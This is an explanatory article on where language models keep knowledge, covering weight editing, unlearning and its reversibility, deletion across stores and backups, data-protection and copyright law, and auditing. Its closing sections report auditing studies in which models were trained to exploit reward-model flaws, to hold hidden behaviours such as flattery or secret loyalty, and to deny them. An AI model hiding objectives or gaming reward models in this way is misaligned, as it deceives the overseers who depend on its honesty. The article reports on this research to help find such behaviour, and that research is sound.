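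If a model reports that a document contradicts what it learned in training, a person can decide which to believe. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, with documents that contradicted facts all five had learned. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually gave the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their responses to the user. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to catch.

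Such a warning would help the hospital whether the page is right or wrong. The pharmacist can fix a wrong page. If the page is right, the warning shows that the old dose is still in the model's weights and that the model may give that dose when the search fails. Without a warning, an operator who trains the model to follow the store has to rely on controlling who can write to the store.

### Editing the weights instead

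If the operator could change 40 mg to 20 mg in the weights, the conflict would disappear. The best-known methods are ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), both by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one MLP block as a table of keys and values. The key $k$ is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of the subject, here the drug's name, and the value is the vector that the matrix produces from it. ROME first searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with "20 mg". It then changes the matrix to

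$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{C^{-1}k}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text.

Because $\hat{k}^\top k = 1$, the drug's key gives $W'k = Wk + (v^* - Wk) = v^*$. For another key $k_2$, the output changes by $(v^* - Wk)$ times $\hat{k}^\top k_2$. This last factor should be close to zero for an unrelated drug, and using $C$ helps keep it small for common text. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

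This kind of edit attaches the new value to one key, and other questions may not produce that key. A standard language model reads from left to right, so its representation of the drug's name contains nothing about the words that follow. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) report in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that the edit works for close copies of the original sentence, less reliably for paraphrases, and hardly at all for reverse questions, such as which drug has a limit of 20 mg. On one test of such questions, published editing methods for standard models gained less than three points.

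Guo and colleagues had more success with diffusion language models, which fill in missing words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides to do so. The team fitted each edit to many partly hidden versions of the statement, in both directions. Correct answers to reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. But most deployed language models still generate text from left to right.

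Editing one fact in a model often fails to change the facts that follow from it. If the maximum dose falls from 40 mg to 20 mg, the number of 10 mg tablets a patient may take should fall from four to two. MQuAKE, a test from 2023, contains questions that combine an edited fact with others. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Edited models could usually repeat the new fact but did very badly on such questions. RippleEdits, also from 2023, tests related facts directly. For example, if an edit adds a person's father, the model should also treat the father's other children as that person's siblings. The editing methods often failed to make these changes.

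In both projects, supplying the new facts as text outside the weights worked better than editing the weights. MQuAKE stored the edited facts in an external memory that the model consulted step by step, and this beat the weight editors by a wide margin. On RippleEdits, placing the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. A model can reason from a sentence in its prompt, while an edited weight affects the answer only if the question happens to activate it.

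QAEdit (2025) showed that earlier evaluations had also overstated how well editing works. Many of them gave the model the correct preceding part of the answer as it generated each token, which no real user would do. When models had to answer ordinary questions without this help, the editing methods succeeded far less often, and performance worsened as edits accumulated. Even Guo and colleagues' editor at least partly corrected only 32.5% of previously wrong answers in one diffusion model and 44.6% in the other.

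These failures are consistent with the finding that a network often has a second set of layers able to produce the same fact. They also make editing the weights a poor substitute for a document store that changes every week. An operator would have to test each edit on paraphrases and implied facts, check that it hadn't damaged other knowledge, and repeat the work whenever the developer released a new model. The documents in a store can stay the same when the model changes, although the operator would still have to test whether the new model follows them.

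### Stale documents in the store

A document store needs upkeep too, because a document can become false without anyone editing it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy had been reversed. In 74 of 83 medical cases, GPT-5.5 answered correctly without help but wrongly when given one outdated document. Adding a document to a store can therefore make a model less accurate than it would be with no store.

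Part of the effect came from the instructions. When given outdated documents without being told to trust them, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. Explicitly telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

Putting dates on documents is a partial remedy. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and gave models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question from one when the advice was still valid to one when it had been replaced. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. But when the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched correctly in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when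 it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

The pharmacist should therefore remove a replaced page from the search index, or at least mark it with the day its advice expired. The software can also rank newer pages higher and look for signs that one page replaces another. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, this reduced the harm from old documents by 4.6 to 10 points, provided the recorded dates were accurate. Always preferring the newest page would cause other mistakes, since a recent leaflet might repeat an old dose.

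Outside a curated store, nobody can remove all the old versions of a document. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined real questions about fast-changing subjects, where older records stay online beside new ones. Frontier models often found all the information they needed but were then misled by conflicting evidence, so better search would not have prevented those errors. A hospital that limits its assistant to a small set of maintained guidelines gives up some coverage but avoids much of the conflicting text a web search would bring in.

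## Whether deleting an entry removes the knowledge

Suppose the hospital's document store contains an old ward newsletter that names a former patient, Anna Weber, and describes her treatment. She never agreed to this and asks the hospital to erase it. An administrator can delete the newsletter in a minute, but the assistant may still be able to describe her treatment if another document repeats the details, another part of the system kept a copy, or the model learned them in training.

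If the model learned them, the hospital needs to have them removed from the weights, which is called unlearning. Retraining from scratch without the newsletter would do this, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Most methods instead adjust the existing weights, and researchers judge these methods by how closely the adjusted model resembles one that never saw the data.

### A test with invented authors

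*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison practical by using fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, covering details such as their birthplaces, books and parents' jobs. Because these authors can't have appeared in pretraining data, a model can learn about them only through later fine-tuning. One copy of a model is fine-tuned on all 200 authors. Another copy, the retain model, is fine-tuned on all except the 2, 10 or 20 authors in the forget set. An unlearning method is then applied to the first copy to make it behave like the retain model.

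A refusal doesn't prove that a model has forgotten something, and neither does one wrong answer. TOFU therefore measures how probable the model finds the correct answer compared with wrong ones. The truth ratio for a question $q$ is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer and $\hat{a}_1$ to $\hat{a}_5$ are wrong answers in the same style. The exponents adjust for length, since long answers are less probable than short ones. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model probably knows the fact. A model that has never heard of the author should give a ratio closer to 1. Unlearning can also overshoot. A ratio far above 1 suggests that the model has learned to avoid the correct answer, which a model without the knowledge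 couldn't do.

The benchmark's main score, forget quality, compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retain model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The score is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting. With ten authors and 200 questions, the gap must reach about 14 percentage points for the p-value to fall below 0.05, so a model could pass while still retaining a few facts.

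TOFU also measures utility, which combines the model's performance on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. Without this measure, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything might look like a success. Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, and none worked well.

### Unlearning by further training

The most obvious method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set (the texts to be forgotten) instead of lowering it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model soon writes gibberish, because the loss has no upper limit and training keeps making large changes to suppress answers the model has already lost.

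Their alternative, NPO, reduces the pressure as an answer becomes less likely. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the model's current probability for an unwanted answer $y$ to a question $x$, divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

averaged over the forget set, where $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure fades. Differentiating shows that each example pushes on the weights $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times as hard as it would under gradient ascent. At the start, $r = 1$ and the factor is 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 0.18 once the answer has only 1% of its original probability.

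NPO, combined with further training on the authors the model should remember, was the first method to give reasonable results when the forget set was half of TOFU, whereas earlier methods had struggled with a tenth. But the formula only makes particular answers unlikely and doesn't require the model to lose the information behind them.

### Deleting the entries instead

An LMLM, which learns to look facts up and copy them, needs no training to forget. Zhao and colleagues adapted a Llama model with 1 billion weights to this design and deleted the store's entries on ten TOFU authors. The p-value rose above 0.05 and utility stayed the same. NPO reduced utility somewhat, including on the authors the model was supposed to remember. Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with Co-LMLM, which also forgot without losing utility.

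Zhao and colleagues checked whether the invented facts had entered the weights during fine-tuning. Under ordinary training, the loss on the facts fell quickly, which suggests the model memorised them. When they left the looked-up values out of the training objective, the loss on those values stayed high.

However, TOFU is an unusually favourable test for a store because each fact appears only in text that the researchers prepared, so they know where to find it. Anna Weber's treatment, by contrast, might also appear in a local news article that the annotation software missed.

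### How much unlearned knowledge comes back

Researchers can often recover facts from an unlearned model even when it no longer gives them in answer to ordinary questions. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes that a model had supposedly forgotten. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on three models. On average they recovered 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. Stronger unlearning might prevent this, but it tends to damage the model's general abilities.

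*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that for most of the models tested, five unlearning methods left facts easier to recover through questions that needed several steps of reasoning than through direct ones. A hospital that checked only whether its assistant would answer "What was Anna Weber treated for?" could therefore miss information that indirect questions would still reveal.

The largest of these studies, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined 398 publicly released models that had unlearned TOFU authors. It measured how accessible the authors' names remained inside the network when the model didn't say them, on a scale where 0 is the level of the retain model and 1 is the level before unlearning. The median was 0.69, and the names were more accessible in 85% of the models than in the retain model. NPO did much better than most methods, with a median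 of 0 and 46% of its models above the retain level. Models trained only to answer "I don't know" had a median of 1, so by this measure the names were typically as accessible as before unlearning.

Models with higher scores regained their lost facts faster when Song and colleagues tried to restore them. But the scores were no better than chance at predicting which facts would return, so Anna Weber couldn't use them to find out whether her details were gone. Developers also couldn't fix the problem by training for a lower score. When the researchers tried this, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back rose from 28% to 39%.

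In two groups of models that a separate test had rated as deeply unlearned, however, only 2.5% and 0% of the facts returned. Training can evidently sometimes remove knowledge from weights, at least for invented facts learned in a short fine-tuning run, but it is difficult for an operator to confirm that a particular fact is gone.

### Weights designed for removal

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tried to make removal easier by preparing for it during training. Each MLP block in their model has 500 shared neurons, which are active for every text, and a pool of 8,000 others. Software uses each Wikipedia article's title to choose 100 neurons from the pool, and the same title always gives the same 100.

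When a fact appears in only one article, those 100 neurons learn it faster than the shared neurons do, because far fewer other articles interfere with them. Once the 100 neurons predict the fact well, the shared neurons have little left to learn from it. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared neurons.

To make a model forget an article, software stops activating the article's 100 neurons. In a model with a billion weights trained on about 6 million articles, the result was close to that of retraining without the article. The model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those it could learn elsewhere. Two other unlearning methods, NPO and gradient ascent, damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In another model, the researchers switched off the neurons for the Harry Potter books. Attempts to recover the text then worked no better than on a model that had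 never seen the books, whereas similar attempts quickly reversed NPO's unlearning. The design didn't noticeably reduce general ability.

But developers have to decide before training what they may later want to remove. If they divide a model by article, they can remove an article but not easily a person mentioned in hundreds of them. Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested larger models or checked whether the separation survives the further training that developers normally do before release.

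Switching neurons off leaves their contents in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could switch them on again. An operator could erase them permanently by setting their weights to zero, but the articles share neurons. The pool has 8,000 neurons and each article uses 100, so each neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles, and erasing the neurons of just 55 randomly chosen articles would erase about half the pool. The design therefore allows only a few permanent deletions from an open-weight model, though it works more like a reliable restriction when the model stays on the developer's servers.

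### Auditing deletions one fact at a time

TOFU's forget quality reduces a whole forget set to one number. It can't reveal whether a surviving answer came from the weights or from something left in the store. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated these routes by asking the same question under three conditions:

- **FULL:** the fact is in the database and retrieval is on.
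- **DEL-ON:** the researchers have deleted the fact, but retrieval is still on.
- **DEL-OFF:** they have deleted the fact and switched retrieval off.

Each fact $f$ links a subject and a relation to a correct answer $o$, as in "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." Let $Y(f, c)$ be the model's answer under condition $c$. Parametric leakage is the share of deleted facts that the model still produces with retrieval switched off, so for a single fact it is

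$$L(f) = \mathbb{1}[\,Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) = o\,],$$

which equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Retrieval-mediated correctness covers answers that the model gets right only with the help of the remaining store:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{1}[\,Y(f, \text{DEL-ON}) = o \ \text{and}\ Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) \neq o\,].$$

Suppose the hospital deletes 200 facts. With retrieval off, the assistant still answers 2 correctly, so leakage is 2/200, or 1%. With retrieval on, it answers 20 correctly, including one of those 2. The other 19 are correct only with retrieval on, so retrieval-mediated correctness is 19/200, or 9.5%. The hospital should then look for the problem mainly in its store.

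Raeesi and Roed audited the released LMLM with 382 million weights. They used its original database and twelve small ones of their own, about countries, politicians and sports. For each subject, the Base version held each fact once. The Alias version held the facts only under alternative names. The Noise version added entries that led to the same answer by another route, such as "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C." The Collision version added similar entries with different answers, such as the country's largest city. Before each test, the researchers deleted the fact under every name on their list and checked that no equivalent entry remained.

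They made 12,228 comparisons, from about 2,000 facts with six wordings of the question for each. Leakage was 0.11%, or about 14 answers. More answers survived through the store:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | 33% | 13.6% |

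In the Noise databases, the model often inferred the answer from a neighbouring entry. After the researchers deleted the entry on the capital of the United States, the search found the one on the seat of government, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." In a Collision database, the search found the entry on the largest city instead, and the model answered "New York City". So deleting an entry can lead the assistant to give a confident false answer. If Anna Weber's record were deleted, the assistant might answer a question about her with the treatment of another patient named Weber.

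One setting probably made both problems worse. The search was supposed to reject entries with a similarity score below 0.6, but if none scored that high, the software returned the closest one anyway. An operator could make it return nothing instead, though many models would then be more likely to answer from their weights.

The average for the Noise databases understates how much knowledge survived deletion. The model couldn't answer the Noise questions about politicians before deletion, so none of those answers could survive. Without those questions, the share of correct answers after deletion would be about 20%. For questions about countries alone, it was between 23% and 46%, depending on how the researchers phrased the question.

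The low figure for the original database also needs caution, because it comes from 4 correct answers to 600 questions about 100 facts, out of a store of 54.6 million. Someone deleting a well-known fact from the full database might find many more entries that imply it.

### How much the low leakage figure proves

The audit's figure of 0.11% is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' tests, in which an LMLM of the same size still completed 38.5% of T-REx statements without its database. Guessing and differences in scoring probably each explain part of the gap. A T-REx answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first five words, while Raeesi and Roed required the whole answer to match.

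The supplementary results suggest that this rule missed some leakage. With retrieval off, none of the model's answers to one set of 100 country questions matched the correct answer, but they contained, on average, 18% of the words in the correct answers. The model may have given some correct answers inside longer sentences that the scoring rejected, though common words or lucky guesses could account for part of the overlap.

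As with Co-LMLM, a low score with retrieval off doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. In the paper's example of a leak, the lookup returns "unknown", and a model that has learned to copy may continue from that word. With retrieval on and nothing deleted, the model answered only 33% to 46% of questions exactly, so the audit couldn't show a successful deletion for more than half of them.

The audit therefore gives good evidence that neighbouring entries can restore a deleted fact, but weaker evidence that the weights do not contain that fact. It also covers only one small model and short facts in English.

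Raeesi and Roed suggest that operators also delete entries very similar to the target, or store all the names for a thing as pointers to one record. Pointers would solve the alias problem. Deleting by similarity is less precise, since it might remove the entry on the largest city along with the one on the capital and still miss a differently worded document that implies the answer. In Anna Weber's case, the hospital would do better to search for her name, patient number and ward, then have a person read the results.

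### Where copies survive

Even a thorough search of the store won't find data kept elsewhere. Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Undone* that deletion has to reach copies, caches and data derived from the original, in systems that engineers mostly built to accumulate data.

The search index holds the newsletter's passages and their vectors, also called embeddings. Deleting the file doesn't delete those passages unless the software recorded which file they came from. Some vector databases also keep a deleted entry's vector, marked as deleted, until they next rebuild the index. A leftover vector can still reveal much of the original text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings.

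Using the assistant creates more copies of the information. A cache may store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions, so a doctor could get the old answer without any search. An assistant that summarises long conversations or keeps notes may have written "Anna Weber, treated on Ward 4" in its own words, which a search for the newsletter's text would miss. Logs often contain the full context of each request, including the retrieved passages. The hospital needs these logs to investigate mistakes, but keeping them makes deletion harder.

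Restoring a backup can undo a deletion months later. If the hospital restores last month's database after a failure, the newsletter returns. The hospital can keep a list of deleted document numbers, without the documents' contents, and delete those documents again after every restoration. Courts can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September.

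The hospital may not control every copy either. In February 2025, the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could still return material from GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private. Lasso noticed this when Copilot reproduced material from a Lasso repository that had briefly been public by mistake. GitHub no longer showed the page, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached it while it was public. Lasso found more than 20,000 such repositories, belonging to over 16,000 organisations. Some contained passwords or access keys.

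Microsoft had stopped showing links to Bing's cached pages in December 2024, but Lasso found that Copilot could still reach the cached data. Copilot's external store was out of date and the owners of the repositories had no way to correct it, so Copilot could expose their data even if the model had memorised none of it. The only safe response to a leaked access key was to cancel it.

The newsletter could also remain in the training data. If the hospital fine-tuned its model on old documents that included the newsletter, deleting it today doesn't remove its effect on the weights. If it also stays in the training files, the next model trained on them will learn it again. A developer that can't reliably remove the knowledge from the current model can at least remove the newsletter from those files, so that the knowledge disappears when a new model replaces the old one.

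### What data protection law requires

In the European Union, Anna Weber can rely on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires an organisation to erase personal data without undue delay when, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data, has lost the person's consent or never had a legal basis for using it. There are exceptions, such as a legal duty to keep records, so the hospital might have to keep her medical file, but it would struggle to justify the newsletter. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request. It must also tell anyone it shared the data with about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

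These duties plainly cover documents, logs and any embeddings that still relate to her. Regulators have disagreed about weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can't demand erasure from the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, held in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data from it or obtain the data through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to use.

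This makes the recovery experiments legally relevant. A developer that cited its model's refusals as proof of anonymity would have to explain why nobody could do what researchers did with the postcodes. According to the opinion, if a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities can impose a fine or require the deletion of part of the training data. If partial deletion isn't possible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate.

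The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, published guidance on RAG in October 2025. It recognises that retrieval can make answers more accurate and that operators can correct or delete the reference documents and their vectors. But it treats the language model as a separate part of the system with its own legal problems, and adding retrieval doesn't make an unlawfully trained model lawful. Deleting the newsletter from the store would deal with the part the hospital runs itself, but the hospital would still need to ask the developer about the language model.

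In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring developers to remove sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in an AI model by accident. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to stop the model from using the data in outputs or disclosing it to others.

### Memorised text and copyright

Copyright law raises a similar question about whether weights contain a copy of a work. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

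On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that the model's weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this counted as copying even though the text existed only as numerical values. Germany's exception for text and data mining allows copying for analysis, but the court found that it didn't cover this lasting memorisation. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was not yet final when it was announced.

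A week earlier, however, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because its weights didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, and the Munich court had seen the model produce the lyrics.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that blocks lyrics in ChatGPT's answers would fix only part of the problem, because the copy in the weights would remain. An external store of lyrics would also contain copies, so OpenAI would need a licence for them. But if the licence ended, OpenAI could remove the lyrics by deleting the files, provided it had kept the lyrics out of training.

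## Auditing a corpus compared with auditing weights

To check that OpenAI had kept the lyrics out of training, an auditor could search the training text, test the model, or do both. How much either method proves depends on the auditor's question. The auditor may want to know whether an item is present, where an answer came from, what has changed since last month, what the system could say that it shouldn't, or whether someone has planted false or harmful material. An auditor at the hospital would have to answer all five questions for the document store and again for the model's weights.

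### Whether an item is present

An auditor who wants to know whether the store still mentions Anna Weber can search for her name. Exact search is fast even in very large collections. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searched all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data. The software first builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. This puts all the places where "Anna Weber" begins next to each other, and the software finds them by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person finds a name in a phone book. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 halvings.

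If the search covers every file and finds nothing, the auditor can certify that the name, as spelled in the search, isn't in the store. The search would still miss "Mrs Weber", "the patient in bed 4", or the name on a scanned page. Searching by vector similarity can find a paraphrase, but it ranks all the passages without separating matches from non-matches, so someone has to decide how far down the ranking to read.

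The vector index needs its own check because it may still hold vectors from a deleted file, and people can't read vectors. The auditor can re-encode all the current documents and compare the results with the index. Any vector without a match came from content that is no longer in the store. This works only if the hospital still has the encoder version that built the index.

An auditor can't search weights for a name, but can ask the model about Anna Weber with retrieval switched off. A detailed, correct answer is strong evidence that the weights hold the information. A refusal or a wrong answer proves little, as the experiments on recovering unlearned facts showed. Once the auditor has a prompt that brings out the fact, it helps to look inside the model. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so a person can follow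 much of the recall. But this doesn't produce a list of everything about Weber stored in the weights.

### Where an answer came from

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant tells a doctor that the maximum dose of a drug is 40 mg. If the hospital logs the passages retrieved for each request, an auditor can find an old ward handbook in the log and look up who added it and when. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether the model used the handbook.

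The nearest equivalent for an answer that came from the weights is a search of the training data. OLMoTrace takes a model's response and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches with the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in OLMo's training data and linked to the original web page.

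Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the response or as evidence for it. A model can learn a fact from one page and happen to phrase it like another. An answer in new words may have no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace does much worse than a competing method at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens when someone has renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace also needs the complete training data, which most developers don't publish.

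Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how the model's loss on an answer would change if developers removed one training document and trained the model again. Actually retraining once for every document would be impossibly expensive, so the estimate uses the finished model:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),$$

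where $z$ is the training document and $z'$ is the answer. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ lists how the loss on that text responds to a small change in each weight. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves. A high score predicts that the answer would become less likely without the document.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 0.5) and document B has (0, 1). Without $H$, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 and B scores 1. Now suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The rest of the training data then constrains the first weight more, so removing A would move it less. Including $H$ divides the first term by four, and both documents score 1.

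Real models have far too many weights to calculate $H^{-1}$, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of whether the method works on pretraining data. The researchers trained small models with and without the sentences that had a particular property, such as containing a grammatical pattern or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or the fact.

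Earlier results for facts were also poor. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that one group tested models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Another group found that keyword search was better than influence scores at finding text that stated the fact. The scores may still reflect real influence, since a document can affect an answer without stating it, but an auditor can't use a high score to prove that a fact came from a particular page.

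### What has changed since last month

To audit the store, software can calculate a hash of each document, a short code that changes if even one character changes. Comparing this month's hashes with last month's shows every document added, removed or edited in between. A version history records the exact words that changed and who changed them, and access logs record who opened each file.

A complete list may still be too long to use. If the store takes in thousands of pages a month, a reviewer could easily miss the one edit that changed 20 mg to 200 mg. Answers can also change when the documents stay the same, because a new encoder or search setting can rank a different page first. The hospital therefore has to keep a history of its software as well as its documents.

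If the assistant can search the open web, nobody can list every page it might read. The hospital can save a copy of each page the assistant opens, which is enough to investigate a past answer. But the hospital can't inspect the pages the assistant will open tomorrow, and their owners can change them without notice.

An auditor can also hash weights. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, a matching hash shows that the weights are identical to last month's. If the hashes differ, the auditor learns only that something has changed. Comparing the two files may show small changes in billions of numbers, but not what those changes do.

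Comparing neurons is more informative. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, matched each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights, both in models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, and in models that had learned other unwanted traits. The method is probably the closest thing yet to a readable list of changes to a model, but it needs the weights of both versions. A hospital that rents a model over the internet has neither set of weights, so it can only repeat the same test questions each month, and it will detect only the changes those questions happen to cover.

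### What the system could say that it shouldn't

An auditor can in principle read every document in a closed store, and so know every sentence that retrieval could supply. But several harmless documents can together support a harmful conclusion. A staff rota might show that Anna Weber was in bed 4 in the second week of March. An incident report might describe what happened to "the patient in bed 4" that week, without a name. Each document could pass a privacy check, but an assistant that retrieved both could identify her. A store of 10,000 documents has about 50 million pairs to check, and 167 billion groups of three. The model can also combine a document with information in its weights, which the auditor would not see by reading the store.

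Auditors usually examine weights through behavioural testing, in which people or other models send the system many prompts and grade the responses. This can reveal harmful responses, but it can't prove that the system will never produce one, because there are always more prompts to try.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested how well auditors with different kinds of access could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included invented research about such flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model concealed this objective when asked. Four teams then tried to find it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found it using a mix of data searches, interpretability tools and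 behavioural tests. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and failed.

One failure in one attempt is weak evidence that auditors need such access. The exercise was also well suited to searching the training data, which described the hidden objective in plain English. Still, it shows that auditing the training data can help an outsider audit the weights, if the outsider is allowed to do both.

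Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise a repeatable test in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

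The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had read documents describing their behaviour. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Tools that look inside the model did worse overall than the best prompting tools, and one meant to steer the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had surfaced.

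These rates may overstate how well a real audit would work. The agent knew there was something to find, and every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

Interpretability tools have improved since then. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, though in an older model. The new figures depend on the cutoff below which researchers ignore an activation and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata treats them as a rough guide.

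Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to predict which passages activate them. Given a description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Closely related passages would presumably be harder to distinguish. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in a model's main pool of neurons, its loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that an auditor could ignore most of those activations.

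That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 models. Within each family, larger models needed more neurons for each token but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number grew about twentyfold. Auditors would therefore have more neurons to examine in larger models, which are the ones that worry them most.

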